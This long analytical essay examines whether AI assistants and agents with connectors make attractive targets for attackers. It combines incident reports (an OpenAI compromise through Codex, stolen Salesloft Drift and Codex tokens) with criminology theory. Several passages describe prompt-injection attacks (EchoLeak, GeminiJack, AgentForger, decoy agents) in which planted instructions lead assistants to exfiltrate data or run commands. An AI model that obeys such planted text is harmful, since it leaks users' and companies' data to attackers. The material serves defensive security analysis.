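The clearest test of how much an attacker can reach through one user's account took place at OpenAI. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron first took control of OpenAI's public help forum through a flaw in software that processes uploaded images. A weakness in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, including several employees. Those accounts also gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub, so the researchers used it to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal repository, and stopped there.

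They needed less than 72 hours from their first look at the forum. Hacktron's own timeline, which gives hours as well as days, dates the break-in to 25 July 2026, and Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, also puts it in late July. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, places these events in June, which is probably a mistake.

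No one disputes that the researchers got in. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their report and later paid them $6,500. It said the award was for the weakness on its own side, because its rules for researchers excluded testing the forum. But The Hacker News noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw, so what is known about it comes from Hacktron.

What a thief could have taken is much less certain. Deutscher cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The researchers chose not to read the code. They believed they could also have reached Slack and email through employees' connectors, but did not try. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did retrieve key data on where OpenAI stores and manages its source code.

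Part of the reach came from the way OpenAI keeps its code, in a monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub can grant access to one repository and withhold another, but cannot separate the folders inside one. An account that can read any part of a monorepo can therefore read all of it. Companies can require a colleague's approval before a change goes in, so that proposing a change isn't enough to alter the product, but these approvals don't limit what an account can read. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that a coding agent can also navigate that much code far faster than a human intruder could.

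Trent blames OpenAI's login design and a missed software update, and argues that AI had little to do with the failure. Those flaws explain how the researchers got into the accounts, but a chatbot account led to the company's code because the employee had connected Codex to GitHub. Without that connection, a stolen ChatGPT account would have exposed that person's conversations and little else.

This reading could be wrong, because the login system behind the forum also manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems, according to Deutscher. If the weakness worked there as well, an intruder might not have needed Codex at all. The researchers stopped before finding out whether it did. Based on what they and OpenAI have published, this case is still the best evidence that connecting an agent can considerably extend an intruder's reach.

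Most headlines were about Anthropic's Claude, which the researchers used to write the attack on the forum. Claude made the attack cheaper, which lowers c in the formula for expected return, but it did not give the employee's account access to anything more. Trent says Hacktron spent under $3,000 on AI across a wider campaign that exploited the same image software at several companies.

Two break-ins in May 2026 show how far an intruder can get without any AI assistant. At GitHub, an employee installed a malicious extension for a code editor, according to The National CIO Review's *GitHub Investigates Internal Repo Leak After Employee Device Compromise*. Voss (2026) puts the loss at around 3,800 internal repositories. At OpenAI, malware infected two employees' devices. The Hacker News reports that the intruders got into only some of the repositories those employees could open and took a small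 number of credentials.

Both break-ins began on employees' devices, and the GitHub one reached far more code without an assistant's help. As with single sign-on, an assistant adds little reach where a developer's login already opens thousands of repositories. It adds the most where it lets an attacker into systems the break-in would not otherwise have reached. A stolen ChatGPT account, for example, would not normally give access to GitHub.

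### The token: Drift and its customers

Drift is an AI chat agent for marketing and sales, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their own customer records, and Salesloft held the tokens for those connections. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, between March and June 2025 intruders got into Salesloft's software development platform and stole the tokens.

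Google Threat Intelligence Group's advisory reports that from 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The thieves could have read the records of any company whose token they held, but they may not have done so in every case. They also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, because some customers had connected Drift to their email. Google and Salesforce then cancelled the tokens. Unlike the tests at McKinsey and OpenAI, this was a real theft, which neither Google nor Salesloft disputes.

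ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* quotes Google's judgment that the thieves' primary aim was to harvest credentials. They searched the exported records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. Customers and support staff often paste such secrets into support requests. An attacker who takes over a connector can therefore get beyond the systems the administrator approved if the records behind it contain passwords to other systems.

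Drift probably doesn't support the premise for any single company. Its token gave access to the Salesforce records that Drift had permission to read, and a thief with the right employee's Salesforce password could probably have read as much. The concentration was at Salesloft, where one break-in yielded tokens for hundreds of organizations. Any supplier that stores tokens for its customers creates the same danger, whether or not it sells AI, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Drift's language abilities played a part. AI matters here only indirectly, because companies that buy assistants and agents approve many such connections, and each one gives a supplier another long-lived credential to store.

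The customers' own login defenses also gave them little protection, because the tokens let the thieves in without an employee's password and without fooling anyone at the 700 organizations. The finance employee's company could train its staff perfectly and still have its contracts stolen through a connector that a supplier failed to protect.

Thieves have since targeted the tokens of AI agents directly. In June 2026 The Hacker News reported on codexui-android, a program that let developers use Codex from a web page and had more than 29,000 downloads a week. The program worked as advertised, but for about a month it had also been sending its users' Codex login tokens to a server the attacker controlled. The report gives no count of the tokens stolen, and downloads are a poor measure of victims because one developer can account for many of them. Each token's reach would depend on what its owner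 had connected to Codex, which could range from a single hobby project to all of an employer's repositories.

Researchers found a flaw in Codex that could have given an attacker the token Codex uses to read a user's GitHub repositories. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attacker could then have moved from one repository to another, particularly in companies that had granted Codex broad permissions, and that an attacker with access to one shared project could have compromised several of the people working on it. OpenAI fixed the flaw. As at Salesloft, the token was dangerous because of the access it had been granted, but here that access had been granted for an AI agent.

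### Planted content

An outsider may not need to break into anything. Researchers have shown several times that prompt injection can make an assistant disclose data.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If she later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with her documents, follow the instructions and send some of what it had gathered to the attacker. She did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

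Noma Security described a similar weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise in December 2025 and called it GeminiJack. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. If an employee's ordinary search turned up the planted item, the assistant could also search her other connected sources and send out what it found. Noma reported no attacks on real companies, and Google changed the product to fix the weakness.

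In these demonstrations, all of the attacker's access came through the assistant. Without Copilot, the attacker's email would have been a strange message in an inbox and would not have exposed any documents. The attacker stole no passwords and exploited no ordinary server flaw.

EchoLeak and GeminiJack gave an attacker less reach than a logged-in account would, however. An intruder who has logged in can ask as many questions as he likes and follow up on the answers. With EchoLeak, an attacker could get only the material in Copilot's context when the employee asked her question, and he had to guess what she would ask about. GeminiJack could reach more because the planted text could name things to search for, and Noma argued that it could have extracted years of email. But the attacker still had to choose the search terms in advance, without knowing what the company had.

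Some leaks of this kind do not involve an organization's connected systems. In March 2026 the security company Check Point reported that one malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak a user's messages and uploaded files. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI had fixed the flaw in February and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Such a leak is a privacy problem, and a serious one for somebody who had uploaded a contract. But the attack reached what the user had put into the conversation, and it does not show that an assistant can open a company's files.

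AgentForger, which Zenity Labs disclosed in July 2026, came much closer to a full takeover. If an employee clicked on a single link that looked like an ordinary ChatGPT address, an attacker could create a new agent inside her organization. The agent would have had nearly the same reach as her account, with its requests for approval switched off. The attacker could have given it tasks of his own instead of having to guess the employee's next question, as EchoLeak required. For tasks an agent does faster than a person, it might have been more useful to him than her password. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June.

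## What attackers take from AI systems

AgentForger would have let an outsider reach nearly everything an employee could open. The argument about concentration holds only if that added access is valuable to attackers as well as to the owner, which is a separate question.

### What makes something worth stealing

Cohen and Felson's 1979 paper named four properties that make a target suitable: value, inertia, visibility and access. Value is how much the offender wants the thing. Inertia is how hard it is to carry off, so the television lost inertia when its weight fell from 38 pounds to 15. Visibility is whether the offender can tell it is there, and access is how easily he can get to it.

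In the British Home Office report *Hot Products*, Clarke (1999) found this list too limited to explain theft. It has to cover assault victims as well as stolen goods, it leaves out why the thief wants the goods, and it stops at the moment of taking, when the thief still has to hide and get rid of them. Clarke replaced it with CRAVED, an acronym for the qualities thieves prefer: concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. Visibility and access became parts of "available", and inertia became "removable".

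Enjoyment is on the list because burglars take televisions and video recorders more often than microwave ovens and food processors of similar value. "Disposable" means easy to sell, and Clarke suggests that how much thieves steal of a product may depend critically on this property. He cites Langworthy and LeBeau, who found that car theft in a neighborhood rose when police set up an undercover operation there to buy stolen cars. The idea is a hypothesis with some support, which Clarke offers as a reason to study markets for stolen goods. If it also holds for data, whether attackers can find a buyer matters more than how much data they can steal.

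Clarke also warns that theft records reflect both what thieves want and what they can steal. Many American supermarkets keep cigarettes at a separate counter, so shoplifting figures understate how much shoplifters want them. Similarly, a key left in a readable file will appear in theft records more often than a contract behind a login, even if thieves would prefer the contract.

### Goods that the owner still has

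Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft. Clarke's closest physical example is a coin taken from a full purse. Almost any data theft is as easy to hide if the thief only keeps the data, but using a stolen password leaves a record of a login.

Moving a lot of data takes time and shows up in logs. Clarke retells the story of Californian silver mines whose wagons and trains were constantly robbed until the owners cast the silver in 600-pound lumps instead of small ingots. An AI assistant does the opposite with documents, condensing them into something easier to steal. An intruder who wants to know which supplier contracts renew before March can take one paragraph instead of a whole folder, which will not set off an alarm meant for large downloads.

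Some AI systems are easier for attackers to find and reach than others. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests) exposed on the internet, of which only 2% required a login at the web level. Anyone can find these endpoints by scanning the internet. Workplace assistants like Copilot usually require the company's ordinary login, so the count is a poor guide to how exposed they are.

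Thieves may well enjoy using a powerful model that somebody else pays for, whereas few would enjoy a spreadsheet of invoices. Like joyriders who choose a car for its performance, they may have no plan to sell what they steal.

Stolen data differs most from a stolen television when the thief tries to sell it. A thief can sell the same database many times, but every buyer knows this, and a rival's secret bid loses much of its value once several people have it. The buyer also has to believe that the documents are genuine, and a respectable firm that buys them takes a serious legal risk. A stolen access key avoids most of these difficulties because a buyer can immediately test whether it works.

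### Four kinds of gain

An attacker can gain information from documents, messages and code, as well as credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. He can gain computing time by using AI models or processors at the owner's expense. He can also gain authority, the power to shape advice or trigger actions, for example by rewriting an assistant's standing instructions or having an agent email a customer from an employee's account.

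The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Theft of 'Hot Products'* describes checklists developed for a British government department to score products on CRAVED before they go on sale. Most products have at least one of the six CRAVED properties, so the scores mainly help distinguish the most exposed products from the moderately exposed. The ratings below are similar rough judgments and assume a thief who works for money.

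| Property | Information | Credentials | Computing time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealable | High: the owner keeps the original | High until someone uses them | Low: it appears on a bill | Medium: it works only while unnoticed |
| Removable | Medium: large exports leave traces | High: a key is one line of text | Medium: he must use it through the owner's account | Low: it exists only inside the company's systems |
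| Available | Medium: mostly behind logins | High: often in settings files and browsers | High: any working key or account will do | Low: few accounts have it |
| Valuable | Very high to a few people | High | Moderate | Very high to a few people |
| Enjoyable | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Disposable | Low, unless the owner will pay | High | High | Low |

Authority scores worst because it is hard to sell. That may not matter to a fraudster targeting one company, since he doesn't need a buyer.

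Information often contains credentials. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes American supermarkets that kept losing incense, baby milk and drinking straws, which seemed unlikely things to steal until researchers found that they were useful for making or taking drugs, or recovering afterward. Similarly, an old support ticket may seem an unlikely thing to steal, but it may contain the kind of password that the Salesloft Drift thieves were searching for.

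### Beside a file server, a mailbox and a password vault

Thieves can target an assistant or other places where companies concentrate their information, such as a password vault. A password vault is a program that keeps all of a person's or a company's logins behind one master password.

| Target | Information | Credentials | Computing time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A large, unsorted volume | Scattered through the files | Some, for mining cryptocurrency | Little |
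| Mailbox | Years of correspondence | Password-reset links for other accounts | None | Mail in the employee's name |
| Password vault | Little | Nearly everything in it | None directly | Whatever the logins allow |
| Assistant with connectors | Several sources, searchable together | Whatever those sources contain | The account's AI allowance | Actions in other systems, if it is an agent |

A vault's contents are the easiest for a thief to sell, because almost all of them are credentials. A file server's contents are the hardest, because the thief has to copy a great deal and then search through it. Attackers already target stores of secrets when they can. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) mentions a case Microsoft observed in which an attacker's AI agent went from scanning public code on GitHub to copying data out of a vault in Microsoft's cloud in about five minutes.

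Figures for stolen logins give a rough idea of how common the alternatives to AI assistants are. SpyCloud's *2026 identity exposure report findings* (2026) counts 1.1 million master passwords for password managers in stolen data, along with 6.2 million credentials and login cookies for AI tools. The AI figure is small compared with the 8.6 billion stolen cookies of all kinds in the same data. Flare (2026) examined 18.7 million logs that malware had produced in 2025, one for each infection, and found company single sign-on or similar credentials in 2.05 million of them. An attacker can use those credentials to open corporate mail and cloud systems without any assistant. The two companies count different things, and both sell protection against stolen logins, so their figures can't be used to rank the targets, but they do show that thieves have many other sources of concentrated access.

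An assistant ranks above a mailbox in the table mostly because of computing time and the range of sources it can search. Adding connectors increases only the range of sources.

### What intruders did on decoy servers

For 90 days, the security company Wiz recorded what intruders did on decoy servers that imitated popular programs for operating AI models and agents. According to its report, *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, the intruders took keys and mined cryptocurrency. Some decoys imitated LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to a company's model providers and can hold a key for each one. Wiz calls this "credential concentration" and considers it one of two reasons such servers attract attackers. The other is that agents accept outside instructions and act on them.

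Intruders on the LiteLLM decoys knew the program well enough to look for its master key in memory, where ordinary password-stealing tools would have missed it. They also checked which company's model the server connected to, which Wiz thinks helped them decide whether to steal the key, use up the owner's allowance or move on. On other decoys, attackers used prompt injection to test whether an agent would run a command, and the successful attempts ended with mining software.

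The search for the master key is good evidence that some attackers value a server for the access it gives them to other systems. The mining is weaker evidence, because it needs only a processor, and a server that had never run an AI model would have worked just as well. Wiz's account shows that the things intruders wanted included keys and computing time, but it doesn't show the proportions because it gives no totals for each kind of attack.

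*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, a smaller study, tracked what thieves did with keys after stealing them. On decoy machines, a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr planted files that appeared to contain logins for Amazon's cloud. These decoy credentials had no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one would reveal a thief. On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets. Within ten seconds it was trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and requesting the cheapest text-generating model that Amazon sells. On 3 September a machine in Brussels did the same, with the same ten-second gap. Amazon refused every request to a model because the decoy credentials had no permissions.

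Over six days the thieves collected 52 sets. They had also asked for the files in which Claude's desktop program and the coding tool Cursor keep their settings, so they were deliberately looking for AI keys. hrbrmstr's post offers three explanations for the quick test on Bedrock: the thief was checking that the login worked before selling it, wanted free use of a model, or was finding out what else the login permitted. A cheap model would suit all three purposes, and the post does not choose between them.

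A different operator took some of the decoy credentials and asked Amazon how many emails and text messages the account could send, which suggests an interest in spam. The same credential can be useful for several kinds of crime, which helps make it easy to sell. But the study is narrow, because the six machines that stole credentials may all have belonged to one person.

### Stolen accounts and the market for them

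Much of the trade in stolen logins begins with an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords, cookies and tokens from an infected computer. A copied session token, which proves that someone has already logged in, may let the thief into an account without a password or a second check. On 2 August 2026, a seller gave away a batch of such data on the messaging service Telegram to attract subscribers. Okta, a company that sells login systems, examined the batch, which came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

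| Provider | Login tokens found | Not yet expired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |

A separate search found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 keys for AI services that still worked.

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines had AI-related tokens depends on counting Google's, which open every Google service, including ordinary email. Anthropic's tokens are a clearer measure, and about 7% of the machines had them. Fewer than a third of those tokens were unexpired, and even an unexpired token may fail if the provider has cancelled it or the employer accepts logins only from known addresses.

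An infostealer infection reveals little about whether the thief wanted AI sessions, because the malware takes them along with other data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly advises analysts to treat handbag thefts separately from thefts of a phone alone, because a phone inside a handbag may be incidental. What happens to the data afterward is more informative. Okta found software for picking AI sessions out of stolen data and a vendor who specialized in selling them, which suggests that people buy them.

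Buyers of stolen AI access want computing time. Okta mentions three recent victims of AI theft. One organization lost nearly $1 million, another lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen key, and a software architect received an unexpected bill for $25,000. The thieves presumably earned less than their victims lost, because resellers undercut the official price. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* that in late August Anthropic cancelled stolen Claude sessions, removed the affected users' saved payment methods and refunded charges it judged unauthorized. Anthropic attributed those thefts to infostealers on users' computers, not to a flaw in Claude.

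Thieves have sold a service this way before. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 31* describes how criminals in the 1990s captured the numbers that mobile phones transmitted near airports and hotels and programmed them into other handsets, which left the original subscribers with the bill. American phone companies' losses reached nearly $450 million in the first half of 1996. The companies then introduced technology that made the numbers much harder to steal and use, and by the end of 1999 this kind of fraud had almost disappeared. Theft of AI access closely resembles this fraud because in both cases the thief takes something he can use or sell immediately, and the owner discovers the theft on an invoice. If providers find a comparable fix, computing time could lose its appeal as quickly, and records from 2026 would then be a poor guide to what thieves want.

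SOCRadar, another security company, analyzed more than a million infostealer records connected with AI services and found over 80,000 corporate domains among them. Fischer (2026), in *Hackers agora miram roubo de contas de IA para acessar dados sensíveis*, explains that this doesn't mean there were 80,000 break-ins, because an employee may have used a work account on an infected home computer.

SOCRadar then examined 482 large companies in 36 countries and eight sectors. It found 5,434 records tied to about 1,500 work email addresses, an average of roughly three addresses per company. Records from the previous 90 days covered 295 of the companies. Antipov adds that 358 of the 482 companies had exposed logins or sessions for OpenAI's services, which accounted for about 90% of the records. SOCRadar attributes this to the number of people who use ChatGPT, often without their employer's approval,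 and doesn't treat it as proof of a weakness.

That seems right, and it shows how the number of thefts differs from the rate. The most popular bicycle in a town may be the most stolen even if each owner runs an average risk. To tell whether thieves favor AI accounts, we would need the number of accounts in use as well as the number stolen, and no one could calculate a theft rate from the companies SOCRadar selected. The count also doesn't show how many of the accounts had connectors. An account that an employee opened without permission may well have had none, though its conversation history could still contain contracts or code the employee pasted in.

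### Keys hidden in two million prompts

With some AI services, the prompt that carries an assistant's extracts passes through several companies before it reaches the model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment by Dragos, a company that specializes in securing industrial systems, to learn whether anyone was stealing secrets from prompts. The team sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a traceable secret, and found thieves at three providers.

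*Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, from KBY Technologies, describes a test that ran from July to November 2026. Each prompt Dragos sent contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a web link or a real key to an empty Amazon account. If anyone used a secret, Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked, along with the model and the route. In the largest breach, the intruder stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

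The attacker tried some of the keys within hours. He listed the stored files, looked for more secrets, and tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock and create new users so that he could come back. The stolen keys were used to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. He evidently sought credentials first, as a way to reach everything else, and free computing was one of the main things he wanted them for.

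Others read the prompts without breaking in. On one marketplace the cheapest seller wins each request, and some sellers offered low prices and recorded what passed through. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that part of these marketplaces' cheap capacity runs on stolen keys. A developer looking for a bargain may therefore be buying stolen computing time without knowing it. If Clarke is right that thieves favor what is easy to sell, a market that automatically finds customers for them strongly encourages theft.

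A Chinese AI laboratory's systems also opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. In one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider the first eight characters of that link, so the people who opened it could have been staff looking into the complaint rather than people reading customers' prompts for their contents. Either way, somebody had kept the full prompt.

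A decoy credential catches only a thief who tries to use it. If the attacker had only read the prompts for prices or product plans, Dragos would have received no alert, so the experiment cannot compare the demand for credentials with the demand for other information. An incident at Together AI, a company that runs models for others, is more revealing. According to Cornelißen, an AI coding agent there published an access token by mistake, and somebody used it to download stored samples of real customers' prompts and searched them for credentials. The attacker may have read the prompts for other information too, but the search for credentials matches what Google reported after the Salesloft Drift theft.

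### Which gains grow with reach

In much of the observed theft, attackers are after keys and free computing power, and much less often the documents that owners worry about. This weakens the premise about value, though more for some of the four kinds of gain than for others.

The value of stolen computing time has almost nothing to do with how much information an AI system can reach. A stolen ChatGPT account with no connectors gives a reseller the same usage allowance as one that can open every department's files. Reports that criminals are hunting for AI accounts therefore show that the accounts are attractive, but not necessarily because of the connected data. If criminals want the allowance, a company's accounts would sell for as much on Telegram after it disconnected every source. Connected documents would still matter to the owner, since a thief who came for the allowance might find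 them or sell the session to someone who looks for them.

An assistant connected to more sources can expose more credentials, but some sources add far more than others. For an attacker who wants credentials, connecting the finance employee's assistant to a folder of signed contracts adds very little, while connecting it to the support desk's tickets, or to code in which a programmer once left a password, may add a lot. A company with ten connected archives that contain no credentials could be a less rewarding target for this attacker than one with a single chat channel where employees carelessly post passwords.

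An agent's authority grows with the number of actions it can take. These studies don't measure attackers' demand for that authority, because a decoy server has no real customers who would act on bad advice or suppliers awaiting payment.

### Spies and extortionists

Decoys on the open internet attract people who scan the whole internet. A spy who wants one company's bid has no reason to break into an unfamiliar server, and he would be foolish to try a key he does not need. The decoy studies would therefore have produced much the same results whether espionage through assistants was common or almost unknown.

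Most of the CRAVED criteria also matter little to a thief who takes documents for his employer. The employer has asked for the documents, so he needs no market for them. Concealment matters more to him than to a thief of computing time, because a rival who learns of the theft can change its bid. An assistant that finds the right document in a few questions suits him well. The objection shows that the studies could have missed a great deal of document theft, but it is not evidence that such theft takes place.

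A thief who extorts the owner of stolen data doesn't need to find another buyer. A burglar could not sell a family's photographs to a stranger, but the family might pay to have them back. The owner can recognize its own files, so nobody has to prove that they are genuine, and the price depends on how much the owner fears their release. The data's value to an extortionist is therefore much closer to its value to the owner than it would be for a thief selling to strangers. It is still lower, because a company that pays gets only a promise that the thief has deleted his copies.

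Extortion gangs have begun to break in through AI servers. Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks that combine two flaws, one of which was also exploited on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys. The link doesn't show whether Qilin targeted those servers for their AI or because they were vulnerable.

How much extortion adds to the payoff depends on how often victims pay. In the example of the ten stores, an attack on the assistant cost $30,000 and succeeded one time in five, so each success had to bring in an average of $150,000 for the attacker to break even. If a gang demanded the stores' full value of $200,000 each time, three in four victims would have to pay. If automation cut the cost of an attack to $10,000, one in four would be enough.

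## Whether attackers choose targets by return

A gang that needs three victims in four to pay has good reason to choose its victims carefully. The premise that attackers respond to expected return depends on them choosing this way, or at least working harder on the most promising victims. Similarly, in routine activity theory, a target's value is part of what makes it suitable. But criminologists have argued for two decades over how much of the theory applies online.

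### Meeting without a place

The criminologist Peter Grabosky suggested in 2001 that online crime was largely "old wine in new bottles", and proposed explaining it with Cohen and Felson's theory. Majid Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, found that many of the theory's concepts applied to online crime with some adapting, but he objected to the requirement that offender and target meet in space and time.

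Burglars find houses along their usual routes and can learn when they are empty. Online, no distance separates an attacker from any target. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) summarizes the objection that virtual places are also too short-lived, and activity in them too disordered in time, for the patterns seen in burglary to hold. If every attacker is always within reach of every target, proximity can't explain why an attacker chooses one target over another.

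Defenders of the theory reply that offender and target still meet online. Reyns and colleagues argued in 2011 that a network of devices can bring them together even if they are never active at the same moment. If an attacker sends a phishing email at midnight and somebody opens it at nine, the meeting takes place at nine. The email in the EchoLeak demonstration fits this description, since it did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a related question. Miró-Llinares and Moneva think meetings may even be more frequent online, because a message can keep catching people long after its sender has left.

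They also replace the street corner with the "cyber place", such as a forum, inbox or website, where people can act without being physically present. In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) define such a place by its location, state and function. They hope to identify the websites, services and programs most likely to attract crime.

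Reinterpreted like this, convergence rules out hardly anything, because potential offenders can reach a public login page at any hour. The rest of the theory then has to explain who becomes a victim, and much depends on whether attackers care how valuable the information behind the login is.

### What surveys found about value

Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) later tested the theory in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, using a sample of 9,161 people in the Netherlands. They examined whether a person's risk of six online crimes, including hacking, malware infection and fraud, depended on value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship. Guardianship meant both technical protection, such as antivirus software, and personal protection, such as awareness of online risks.

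Visibility clearly affected whether people became victims. Results were mixed for accessibility and personal guardianship, while technical guardianship and value, meaning how much people had that could be stolen, had almost no effect. On its face, the result for value counts against the premise that attackers choose targets by return.

Later tests have had equally mixed results. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (Ahmad and Thurasamy, 2022) compared 23 studies of hacking, malware, phishing, fraud and identity theft. Online shopping and banking tended to raise people's risk, and instant messaging and forums tended to raise their risk of hacking and malware. Some studies linked higher income to hacking and malware, and better education to identity theft, but most found that posting personal details online had no effect.

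Antivirus software seemed to offer little protection. In some of the studies, its users suffered more attacks than other people, perhaps because they had installed it after an earlier attack. A study that followed the same people over time found that victims increased their protection after an attack, but this did not lower their later risk.

Ahmad and Thurasamy blame much of the inconsistency on crude measures. Hours spent on a social network, for example, are a poor measure of what someone revealed there. Results also depend on the crime studied and the research method. Junger, Montoya and colleagues, in *A routine activities analysis of cybercrime in Europe*, found general support for the theory among 17,811 Europeans. Jansen and Leukfeldt interviewed 30 victims for *Phishing and Malware Attacks on Online Banking Customers in the Netherlands* and concluded that a target's suitability had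 only a marginal influence.

### Why a company is a different kind of victim

The review left out studies of organizations, and its results are a poor guide to them. Surveys of individuals often use income or education as a proxy for value, but someone sending a million phishing emails can see neither. Herley's work on scaled attacks would predict the same weak result. That result may mean that attackers did not know what their victims had, rather than that they did not care. Attackers can learn much more about a company, because its size, industry and customers are often public.

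Companies also differ far more than survey respondents do. One firm may earn a million times as much as another, which gives an attacker a much stronger reason to choose between them. Deliberate attacks on individuals may also be too rare for a survey to detect. If attackers single out one person in 10,000 for what that person has, a sample of 9,161 would contain about one such victim, among thousands of people who encountered only mass-produced fraud.

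*Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments* reports interviews with security experts about data theft from organizations. It separates how thieves select a target from the choices they make during the attack, and finds the theory at least as relevant to what thieves do during an attack as to how they first encounter a target. The experts' view of the thieves is secondhand, but it draws on experience with many cases.

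According to VU Amsterdam, research by Madarie found that data thieves explore a network before acting and choose targets by ease of access as well as by the value of the data. A company with valuable data and strong security may therefore attract less attention than one with less valuable data and weak security, as the formula for expected return implies.

*An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks* used records of 138,361 defacements, in which an intruder alters a website, on sites hosted in the Netherlands between 2011 and 2017. Attackers who reported different motives tended to pick different targets. The study found only partial support for routine activity theory. Defacement is very different from data theft, but the result is a reason not to treat "attackers" as one group with one idea of a good return.

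### Busy places and tempting ones

*Criminality of place* (Brantingham and Brantingham, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of places that suffer a lot of crime, crime generators and crime attractors. A crime generator brings many people together for ordinary reasons, and some of them take an opportunity they happen to notice. A crime attractor draws offenders who already know what is there and go looking for it. Miró-Llinares and Moneva give a full parking lot during a concert as an example of a generator and a jewelry store as an example of an attractor.

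Automated scanning and infostealer infections are the closest online equivalents of passing traffic. If attackers reach the finance employee's assistant only by these routes, it is like a car in the parking lot. It is an attractor if they seek it out because it gives access to her company's mail, contracts and code. The argument about concentration depends on assistants being attractors, at least for the conclusion that they draw more attacks.

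A count of attacks cannot show whether attackers choose targets by return, because targets with much to steal and targets with little both suffer many. A better test would compare similar accounts that face the same scanning and malware, some with many connected sources and some with none. If attackers take over both at the same rate, the connected data isn't attracting them. A company could also disconnect its sources and announce the change. Attempts to break in should then fall if the data was attracting attackers, and otherwise continue much as before.

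An attacker's effort before getting in is also evidence of how he chose the target. Someone who spends a week finding out which staff have broad access, or pays extra for a login at one particular company, has chosen that target deliberately. Even then, he may want computing time rather than the connected documents.

### Searching for AI by name

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes attackers who searched for cloud storage whose names followed the conventions of common AI tools. The security company Sysdig observed the intrusion on 28 November 2025. It began with working credentials that the attackers found in publicly accessible storage with such a name, which held data for AI models to draw on when answering questions.

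The attackers gained administrator access within ten minutes, then copied stored secrets, logs and internal files. They also looked for AI agents and knowledge bases (collections of documents that an AI system searches), but the victim had set up neither. After checking that the account wasn't recording what users asked its AI models, they ran nine models at the victim's expense. Finally, they rented a machine suited to training AI, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes.

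Herley argued that a targeted attacker needs an outward sign of where the value is, and the storage's name gave these attackers one. The intrusion is therefore good evidence that some attackers select AI systems on purpose, but much weaker evidence that they select them for the information they concentrate. Brucato and Clark could not determine the attackers' final goal and suggest it was either to train a model or to resell the computing power. The attackers searched for knowledge bases, but they also listed the contents of more than ten other cloud services, so the search may not reflect a particular interest in documents.

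Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who targeted the AI industry after breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one of the earlier break-ins, he took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He later obtained one AI vendor's keys to several providers' models by planting instructions in the vendor's automated testing system, and he used similar techniques to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

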